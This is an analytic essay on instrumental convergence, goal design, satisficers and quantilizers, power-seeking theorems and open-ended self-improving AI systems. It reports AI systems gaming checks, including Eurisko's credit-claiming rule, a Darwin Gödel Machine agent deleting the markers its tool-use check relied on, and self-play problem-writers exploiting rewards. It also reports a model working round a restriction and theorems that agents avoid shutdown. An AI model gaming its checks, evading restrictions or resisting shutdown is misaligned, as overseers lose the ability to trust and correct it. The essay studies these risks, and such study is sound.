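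Bostrom also uses pi as an example, but he imagines an *agent* whose only final goal is to calculate more digits. Such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources, because it predicts the results of its actions and picks the ones that produce the most digits. Self-improvement of this kind requires an agent that can choose to change itself, a change that would help, and enough remaining work to make the change worthwhile, and an endless task guarantees only the last of these.

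Long completable tasks can provide enough work too. In the example, fourteen redesigns make the machine 16,384 times as fast, and it then finishes the task in 61 hours. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* argues that an AI built for limited tasks needs only as much power as those tasks require, while one pursuing open-ended, long-term goals would presumably improve itself as far as it could. It adds that an AI built for limited tasks would not automatically refrain from self-improvement. This matters because one of its examples of a limited task is curing cancer, which might require abilities far beyond any person's.

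### Why an agent might leave itself alone

Omohundro noticed a cost that the redesign example leaves out. If a change to its software subtly altered an agent's goals, the agent might work against its present goals for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected agents to study themselves carefully before making changes. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, goes further and argues that many would decide against it. His argument has four steps:

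1. Developers reward a system for making paperclips. In training, it bends metal into shape, and it comes to value bending metal for its own sake.
2. The system trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting.
3. The successor makes more paperclips, but it also competes with the first system for metal.
4. The first system cannot simply copy its own goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

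Experiments provide evidence that systems can learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes an AI trained to open chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half of them were useless.

According to Salib, a system's behaviour depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and giving a successor the right goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and passing on goals the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level until AI systems work out how to pass on their goals, "at least if AIs have their way".

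The argument applies most strongly to training a new model. It applies less to running the same model on faster chips, or to rewriting its code so that it gives the same answers with less computation. Salib accepts that better hardware is a lower risk, though he notes that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities.

The argument is also weaker for endless goals. If an agent only has to finish a task eventually, it gains nothing from a redesign with even a 1% chance of changing its goal. In the endless task whose results lose half their value with every 100 hours of delay, each redesign multiplies the expected value by 1.41 if the goal survives, so an agent that maximises expected value would accept up to a 29% risk of losing its goal each time. After ten redesigns at a 20% risk each, the original goal has only an 11% chance of having survived, but the expected value is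 still more than three times its starting level.

### Where an endless objective can sit

In these examples, the endless objective is the system's own goal, what it tries to bring about when it acts. An endless objective can also be part of the training signal, or belong to the organisations that build the system.

The *training signal* is the score that developers use to adjust a model. Further training can often lower prediction loss a little more, but the trained model doesn't necessarily try to lower its loss. Salib compares this with evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left. But people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution has not changed that. Similarly, a model trained on an endless signal may not have an endless goal. A model trained only on problems with definite answers could also pick up an open-ended goal. Some training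 methods keep the signal going by producing new problems without end, but this doesn't determine the model's goals either.

Competing organisations can keep a loop going even if no AI system has any long-term goals. The pi records are a small example. In Numberworld's *News (2025)* (2025), the program's author describes a race between hardware media outlets. One outlet had wanted the record for a long time, and its preparations exposed yet another bug in the program. The program got this attention because people wanted the record, although it had no goals of its own.

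The economist Robin Hanson imagined a more ambitious version in *Fund UberTool?*. His fictional company spends millions on a set of tools that help to improve one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. The tools need not have any goals, because the company decides to start each new round of improvement.

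Rivalry gives companies a further reason to keep improving their models. Suppose two AI companies with equally good models each earn $10 billion a year, and a better model costs $2 billion to train. If only one company trains it, that company's income rises to $15 billion and the other's falls to $5 billion. After paying for training, the first company has $13 billion instead of $10 billion. A company whose rival trains a better model has $8 billion if it trains one too and $5 billion if it doesn't. Each company therefore ends up with more money by training, whatever its rival does, but when both train, each has $8 billion instead of $10 billion. Their models are then equally good again, and they face the same choice about the next one.

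These numbers don't include the new customers that better models attract, and those customers would give even a company without rivals some reason to continue. They also cover only one round of the choice. Companies that expect to face each other repeatedly, and can verify what the others are doing, may be able to agree to stop.

An AI system could be indifferent to self-improvement, or even opposed to it, and still help to build its successor because a company told it to. Salib accepts that an arms race could lead to self-improvement that no individual AI wanted, but replies that AI systems may be better than people at cooperating to avoid such races. Cooperation would help only if the AI systems had enough control over the research to stop it, and at present the companies decide who gets the chips.

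Giving AI systems only tasks that can be completed would not end this loop either. Every training run finishes, but a company that wants a better model than its rival's can always start another. Rising costs are more likely to slow the loop, because competition also limits the time a company has to recover them. If each new model costs more than the last and rivals overtake it within six months, the company has only those six months to earn the money back.

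## Whether a system with a completable goal would stop

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that even an agent with a single completable task might never stop working on it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make a million paperclips. It makes them and counts a million, but its cameras or memory could be faulty. A sensible agent would therefore "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, and it could always lower that probability a little by doing more. John Danaher quotes the passage in a 2014 commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and adds that Bostrom imagines the agent building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

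The agent's next step depends on how the goal is worded. If it has to make *at least* a million paperclips, it can make extra ones in case it has miscounted. Extras would violate a goal of *exactly* a million, so the agent puts its effort into counting instead. Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for the danger that an agent turns more and more of the world into equipment for a goal that sounds modest.

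### What another check is worth

Suppose the agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. After its first count, it believes there is a 1% chance that the number is wrong. Each further check has a 90% chance of finding and correcting any error, so it cuts the chance of a wrong number to a tenth of what it was.

| Further check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
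| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.000009 |
| 5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000009 |

The gains add up to less than 0.01, however many checks the agent makes. But each gain is above zero, so if checking has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop.

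Now suppose each check subtracts a millionth of the value of success. Only the first four checks are then worthwhile. If each check subtracts a thousandth as much, only three more become worthwhile. Even a very small loss per check therefore ends the checking quickly, and Bostrom's argument needs that loss to be zero or nearly zero.

People stop counting because they have other uses for their time, energy and money. An agent whose only goal is to make a million paperclips has no other use for these once it has made them, so it might keep checking its count. Checking has a downside for the agent only if it has a second goal or if the check could spoil the result. For example, building a giant computer to check the count might carry a one-in-a-million risk that people intervene and destroy the paperclips. The computer would not be worth building once the agent's doubt fell below one in a million.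 That risk protects people only as long as they are able to intervene.

The example leaves out that repeating the same check stops helping after a while. A recount with a faulty camera gives the same wrong answer. To reduce its doubt further, the agent needs new kinds of evidence, such as from a second camera or a better computer. These cost more, so an agent that cares about costs stops even earlier, while one that doesn't keeps building more equipment.

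### Deadlines, budgets and caps on confidence

A system whose goal has a deadline may still keep working after the task is done. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the broomstick in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal covers a small space and a short time, and the score can't exceed 1. But the broomstick can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so each extra bucket slightly raises its expected score, and it keeps pouring until one o'clock and floods the workshop.

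A deadline therefore limits how long an agent has a reason to work, but not how much it does in that time. If the broomstick has built helpers, they might also go on pouring after the deadline.

Deadlines weaken the case for self-improvement, as in the redesign example. *Superintelligence 12*, a later set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that goals that take few resources to fulfil have the same effect.

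Members of the reading group also suggested limits on energy, computing steps and the area in which the agent may act. If the limits hold, the checking ends when the budget runs out. But it is hard to decide what counts towards the budget. The member who proposed an energy limit wanted it to include everything under the agent's control, but could only say that it would "somehow" do so. If the limit covers only the agent's own computer, an agent that is still seeking more certainty has a reason to evade it, as it would with a computing budget for self-improvement.

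A cap on confidence removes that reason, because once a plan reaches the cap, more effort no longer makes it better. In Arbital's version, the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. An agent with this rule would make none of the checks in the table, because it is already 99% confident after its first count.

Bostrom replies that the agent might still reach 95% in a way no person would choose. Arbital accepts the point, since flooding the workshop also passes the test. But this reply is weaker than the original argument, which gave the agent a positive reason to seize resources. The reply shows only that the rule doesn't forbid it. The agent's behaviour then depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it chose the plan that uses the least energy, it would not flood the workshop, but it would have a new quantity to minimise and might do so by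 making someone else carry the water.

In Yudkowsky's proposal for *task-directed AGI*, an AI built for limited tasks, limiting the main goal is only the first step. A broomstick that stops at 95% might contain a subprocess whose job is to use memory as efficiently as possible. That job has no end, so the subprocess could keep seeking improvements after the cauldron was full. The question on Arbital is therefore whether *every* subprocess is limited in the same way. Engineers could check this in a system they had built from separate parts. But a neural network acquires its methods in training, and nobody can yet list its subprocesses, let alone show that each one is limited.

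### Agents that settle for enough

An agent with a cap on confidence is a *satisficer*, which accepts any outcome above a set level rather than looking for the best one. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon. They doubt that satisficers are safe, because a sure way to reach the set level is to build a powerful agent that pursues the goal.

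Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, set out this objection. A *maximiser* always picks the action with the highest expected value. His argument has four steps:

1. A satisficer wants a plan that is good enough, but such a plan may be complicated to work out.
2. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well as the satisficer.
3. For a system that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be simple.
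4. Becoming a maximiser can therefore be the easiest way to get a good enough result.

Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find a very good way to forbid them from turning themselves into maximisers. This conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. If a satisficer already has an acceptable plan, it has no need to change itself. If it doesn't, becoming a maximiser is one acceptable plan among many, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which plan it will choose.

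A reader replied to the post with a case in which rewriting is the only acceptable plan. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she turns them down. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so her expected result is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and have an expected result of 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

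But she needs to do this only if she makes each choice separately. If she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, she can decide to refuse the nine and stay a satisficer. Armstrong answered that such an agent would then often *behave* like a maximiser. Another reader disagreed, because the agent could still pick any strategy above the threshold.

The definition of "enough" also matters. An agent that requires an expected nine paperclips would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹, because the expected number is ten, even though it will almost certainly get nothing. A designer could prevent this by giving no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, which makes the gamble worth almost nothing. But the expected value can then reach nine only if the agent is certain it has nine paperclips, so it would again keep checking endlessly unless the designer set the target slightly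 lower.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* restricts which plans the agent is likely to consider. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explains the design. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as a list of possible actions with the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected value, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up, for example, 1% of the probability, and picks one of those at random.

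Keeping 1% of the probability makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million times, the quantilizer would do it at most once in 10,000. Its expected harm is likewise at most 100 times that of copying the person. Keeping the top 10% instead lowers the limit to ten times. Taylor proved that no other method does better within such a limit.

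Quantilization gives some protection against both endless checking and Armstrong's objection. A person who had made a million paperclips might count them twice, but would almost never build a planet-sized computer or a maximiser. Because these actions are so rare in the base distribution, they remain rare in the quantilizer's choices, however highly they rank.

A quantilizer gets this protection by staying close to human behaviour, so it gives up much of what a more capable system could offer. For example, few people acting as they usually do would ever prove a famous theorem, so the top 1% of human actions contains very few that would. The guarantee also applies to each choice separately. If an agent takes a 1-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions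 tend to be very good or very bad.

### When a goal leads to seeking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also tried to prove when an agent will take resources it has no direct interest in. Their model divides the universe into regions. In each region the agent can use resources or gain new ones, and it chooses the overall plan whose final result it values most. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gains resources and makes up for any it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since they take energy to make but later replace it.

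Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, and a cheap lunch is available there that fits with the rest of its plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three results:

- At least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region.
- If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, *every* best plan takes them.
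- This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

The model has no uncertainty, so an agent that can already make its million paperclips can't do any better with more resources, and only the first result applies. Neither taking the resources nor leaving them alone would harm its goal. If we add Bostrom's doubt to the model and more resources raise the chance of success even slightly, the second result applies and every best plan includes taking them. That conclusion again depends on the assumption that taking the resources causes no permanent loss, which is part of the definition of a cheap lunch.

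The agent in these proofs is also a perfect maximiser and is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this makes their model unsuited to predicting when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way. The model can represent self-preservation and self-improvement only crudely.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. It studies agents that always act in the best possible way in a world with a finite number of states, where each state has a reward. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets an average reward of 0.5, while an agent that can choose which of two states to stay in averages two-thirds and so has more power.

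A later paper gives an example from Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end with the player dying at once, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four, so staying alive is the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is one final state and staying on leaves many others within reach.

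"Most goals" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, counting each equally. But designers don't choose goals at random. A designer who gives the highest reward to "task finished and machine switched off" has chosen one of the unusual arrangements in which stopping is best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

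An agent does not have to be perfect to have this tendency. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced perfection with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. Suppose that for every setting that makes a system choose death, swapping parts of that setting produces two different settings that make it choose a fruit. At least twice as many settings then lead to a fruit as to death. The theorem does not cover a system that chooses death whatever its settings, because that system is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful learning methods will be easier to retarget, since people want to give the same system many tasks.

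A satisficer can have the same tendency. Suppose it accepts any outcome worth at least 5 and picks among the acceptable ones at random. In four of the six orders, death and one fruit are acceptable, so it picks each half the time. In the other two, only the fruits are acceptable, so it always survives. Death is therefore never more likely than survival, and sometimes less likely. But an agent that keeps its options open in a game would not necessarily seize a planet. The theorems cover how many goals favour survival, not how much an agent would take.

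In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow argues that random goals support Bostrom's view much less than people assume. Resources may be useful to an AI, he argues, without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire, for example, would help him get many things he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

Gallow then imagines an agent whose desires are random. No possible world is more likely than another to please it, and knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes the others. He assumes it can care about everything, including how an outcome comes about. It might want to calculate pi, for example, but dislike interrupting the calculation to take over the Earth. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings it more resources. With three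 possible actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

He does find some biases:

- If the agent's liking for each world follows a bell curve, it is more likely to choose actions with more predictable results. Becoming more intelligent may make the future *less* predictable, so this bias may count against self-improvement.
- In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
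- It is more likely to choose actions that could lead to more choices later.

An agent that prefers to have later choices does not necessarily prefer to survive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Most possible strategies begin with roulette, so an agent that commits to a randomly favoured strategy will probably play.

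The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the second bias. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow and the earlier papers disagree mainly about what agents care about. In his model, an agent is as likely to dislike seizing resources as to like it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to how it reaches its goal. The instruction "make a million paperclips" describes such an agent, since it doesn't specify the means. But an AI trained on human text may fit neither model, because it may have many preferences about means that aren't random. Gallow concludes that researchers need evidence about the desires, if any, that AI systems will have.

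### The Riemann hypothesis

For decades, the standard example of a harmless goal with terrible consequences was a mathematical proof. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers to help with the proof. In Bostrom's version, the machine uses up the whole solar system.

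On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ending the search for a proof.

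Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran further computer checks, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). They confirmed both the result and a shorter version, of only 76,000 lines, that had appeared on 25 November. A tiny doubt remains because Lean itself could contain an error. But unlike Bostrom's agent, people have other uses for their time and computers, which gives them a reason to stop checking.

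The project had a definite end that a program could check, and a person supervised the work and guided the approach. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So a project of this kind can solve even a very hard problem and then end.

None of this tests what an unconstrained agent would do. Minsky and Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal was the proof and which could take whatever it needed, while Claude worked with a mathematician who guided the approach. In such a project, a system that would seize more computers if it could might look the same as one that would not. There is also some evidence that models given a limited task do not always stay within its limits. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations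 and internal use* that its models had sometimes worked round a restriction when they should have stopped.

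## Learning systems that keep setting themselves new problems

Some researchers want to build learning systems that never run out of problems. Whenever the system masters one, it or the program that trains it comes up with another. If this worked indefinitely, new abilities would keep appearing for as long as someone paid for the computing power. The search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, could end, because people had chosen the problem and a computer could check the answer.

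### What makes a system open-ended

Researchers call such systems *open-ended*. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term with the help of an observer, who watches a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both:

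- *novel*: whichever future product the observer considers, a still later one is harder to predict (for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T));
- *learnable*: seeing more of the earlier products makes any given later one easier to predict (ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T).

An error equal to T − t would meet both conditions. After seeing 10 products, the observer has an error of 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so later products are harder to predict. After 15 products, the error for the 20th has fallen to 5, so seeing more products has improved the prediction.

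A program that prints pi has an endless task but is not open-ended in this sense. An observer who works out the formula can predict every digit. The digits look random to anyone else, so seeing the earlier ones doesn't help them predict the later ones.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer and on how long they watch. If a system designs aircraft, a mouse learns nothing from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with far greater knowledge may find nothing new in them. A system can be open-ended for a month and then stop surprising its observer. Despite this definition, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) states that the field still has no rigorous one.

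Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A superhuman AI can do a wide range of tasks better than any person.
2. One of those tasks is discovery, through which people and societies build up knowledge.
3. To keep making discoveries, the system must keep producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from.
4. A model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot do this forever, because an observer who has learned the collection has nothing left to discover in it.
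5. The system therefore has to form its own hypotheses, test them against evidence and choose what to learn next.

Step 3 makes human understanding part of the requirement. An AI whose discoveries nobody could follow would not be open-ended for human observers, but it could still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues regard such a system as unsafe and not much use. That is a reason to want open-endedness, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI needs it. They also accept an exception to step 4. A model trained on fixed data might still make discoveries while in use if something outside the model checks its ideas.

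They also expected gains from scaling up training on passively collected data to level off soon. OpenAI's pretraining loss has instead fallen faster since early 2026, although that figure does not show how much of the gain came from such data.

### Eurisko, the Gödel machine and PowerPlay

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It arrived at numbers, primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), but then its progress levelled off. Lenat's explanation was that the rules were made for sets and worked poorly on numbers, and that AM couldn't write new ones.

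Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could write new rules by sometimes applying its rules to each other. It also applied them to a subject and raised the scores of those that led to something valuable. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller. He won in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers had changed the game's rules. But he had gone through Eurisko's results after each run and thrown out the bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

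One of Eurisko's rules soon earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that the rule added its name to the list of contributors whenever another rule led to a valuable discovery. Eurisko's gains depended on Lenat to catch such flaws and supply new subjects. He later turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite its own code. While it works on a task, part of it searches through possible proofs. It makes a change only if it proves that the change would bring a higher expected score than continuing the search. The change can affect any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

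Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classes the Gödel machine as a brute-force method that is optimal in theory but not feasible in practice. It is rarely possible to prove that a change will be useful. For example, an extra testing tool may or may not help a programming agent, depending on how its language model was trained, and the only way to find out is to try it. Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, so there are no gains to measure.

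Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay*, from 2011, invents its own problems. It searches for the simplest combination of a new task and a change to its problem-solver such that the old solver fails at the task, while the changed solver succeeds and can still do every earlier task. It then adopts the change and searches again.

This loop can't run out of problems as long as there is something the solver can't do. But each new task lengthens the list of old ones to recheck, and the simplest unsolved problem may be worthless. A solver that can add three-digit numbers could go on to four digits, then five, without learning anything else. The published experiments used small neural networks and simple tasks, so they don't show how well PowerPlay would work with larger networks and harder tasks.

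### Worlds that get harder: POET and XLand

POET, which Rui Wang, Jeff Clune and others created at Uber AI Labs in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. UBC Computer Science (2021) describes how it builds the courses, assesses the walkers and sets their next challenge without human involvement. The loop has four steps:

1. Pair each course with a walker and train the walker on it.
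2. Make small random changes to the courses.
3. Keep the new courses that pose a different and suitable challenge.
4. From time to time, try walkers on each other's courses and move any that do better there.

According to Hughes and colleagues, moving walkers between courses eventually lets them manage courses they could not master through direct training, because skills from other courses serve as stepping stones. But POET can only vary the terrain. Once a walker can cross every terrain the generator can produce, it has nothing left to learn until a person expands the generator's range, as Wang and colleagues did in a second version in 2020.

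DeepMind's XLand offers far more variety. This simulated three-dimensional world has 25 billion possible tasks, each combining a landscape with a game. Training favours the tasks from which the agent can learn most at its current level. One agent, AdA, kept acquiring new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues think that ten times as much computing power would almost certainly have exhausted the novelty. A larger neural network and a larger set of tasks each helped the agent handle more situations, but people had to supply both.

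### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments. Their system improves a programming agent, which consists of a language model and the scaffold around it. The model stays the same, and the agent rewrites the scaffold:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a change to its code.
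3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, which are based on real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000 in language model fees. The improvements were the kind an engineer might make, such as letting the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or having it try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

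In one comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, and scores rose at first but soon tapered off, so the improved agents were also better at making improvements. In the other, which removed the archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

People had fixed the language model, the tests, the rules for choosing parents and the procedure for turning failures into proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

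Their design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at rewriting itself. That is plausible for programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let their agents edit the improvement procedure too. Over 100 rounds, the agents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper rose from 0% to 71%. Part of that gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first agent failed to do.

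A further experiment tested whether the improvement procedure had itself improved. The original version made no progress in 50 rounds of trying to build an agent to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A version that had evolved on paper reviews and robot training made substantial progress on the same task. This is stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement than a rising score. As Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a series of better agents doesn't prove that the system has become better at improving them. But the model, the tasks and the scoring were again fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

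### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves programs that solve a problem but does not modify its own code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the best programs found so far, an evaluator scores the results, and the best of these go into the next round. The user normally provides the evaluator, a description of the problem and a starting program.

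AlphaEvolve's best-known early result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. DeepMind gave no single figure for the number of rounds or the price, but reported that thousands of outputs from the language model were enough, where an earlier system had needed millions. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

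AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the model it uses, and cut total training time by 1%. This is self-improvement, but the gain is small. If every generation shortened the training of the next by 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

Each search levels off when the program is close to the best possible, or when the language model stops producing useful ideas. Further progress then requires a person to set up a new problem, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve gave valid solutions. Other groups have built similar systems, including the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine tests.

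### Models that write their own training problems

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve leave the language model unchanged. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model changes its own internal numbers by training on problems it has written. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The computer then hides the program, the input or the output, and the model, now as solver, must work out the missing part. The computer can check the answer because it has run the program.

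The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. Otherwise, its reward is the share of attempts that fail. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75, and if it succeeds in seven, the reward is 0.125. As the solver improves, old problems bring less reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from about 40% to about 50%, without any human-written problems at this stage. But it had already learned from human text in pretraining, and people chose the three types of problem, the reward formula and the model's size.

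Longer runs tend to stall. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), nothing limits this kind of learning in principle, but in practice the problem-writer learns to earn rewards with artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. It might, for example, add pointless conditions to an easy theorem. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, propose rewarding variety to counter the same fault. Variety is hard to measure, though. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes problem-writers that change the wording but keep testing the same skill, or return to old types of problem after a few rounds.

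*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* adds a third role, in which the model judges whether each new problem is natural and relevant to a set of unsolved target problems. In formal theorem proving, this version took fewer than 80 rounds to surpass the highest level that the best ordinary reinforcement learning seemed able to reach. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each. The gains lasted much longer, but the model did not create the target problems itself.

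Problem-writers can find other shortcuts. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the problem-writing model earned rewards for problems that moved the solver towards a set of reference proofs, and it learned to copy the examples it had seen. Giving more weight to new problems reduced the copying. The model then matched the coverage an older method had reached after 150 rounds, using 40% fewer hours of computing.

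### Why gains level off

The most visible limit is the environment. POET runs out of terrains and XLand eventually runs out of useful tasks. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and Li, 2026) tried to remove this limit by letting a model generate training data with any program a computer can run. A second model learned to predict this data. Both started from random numbers and saw no human data, yet the second also got better at predicting real data, improving along a regular curve as computing power increased.

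This early experiment suggests that a wide enough environment can delay the levelling off for a long time. Such an environment also makes it harder to choose problems, since almost all possible programs produce trivial or random output. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats the learning half of the cycle as largely understood, but generating new problems that sustain progress as still unsolved.

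A weak measure of quality causes trouble even in a rich environment. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a modern counterpart to Eurisko's credit-claiming rule. In an attempt to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used, one version of the agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that self-play works remarkably well where a program can verify the answers. Collapse is the default where the training data are unfiltered or the reward is not tied to reality.

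Board games avoid this because their rules determine the winner, however strong the players become. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that for improvement across many fields, the judge may have to improve as well. A model that trains on its own output without an outside judge can only draw out what it already contains. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) finds that once this is used up, further training amounts to the model imitating itself.

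The third cause is a fixed underlying model. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. If it were run on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. Each faster version uses the same method, so it soon finds nothing left to fix. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its model is similarly limited.

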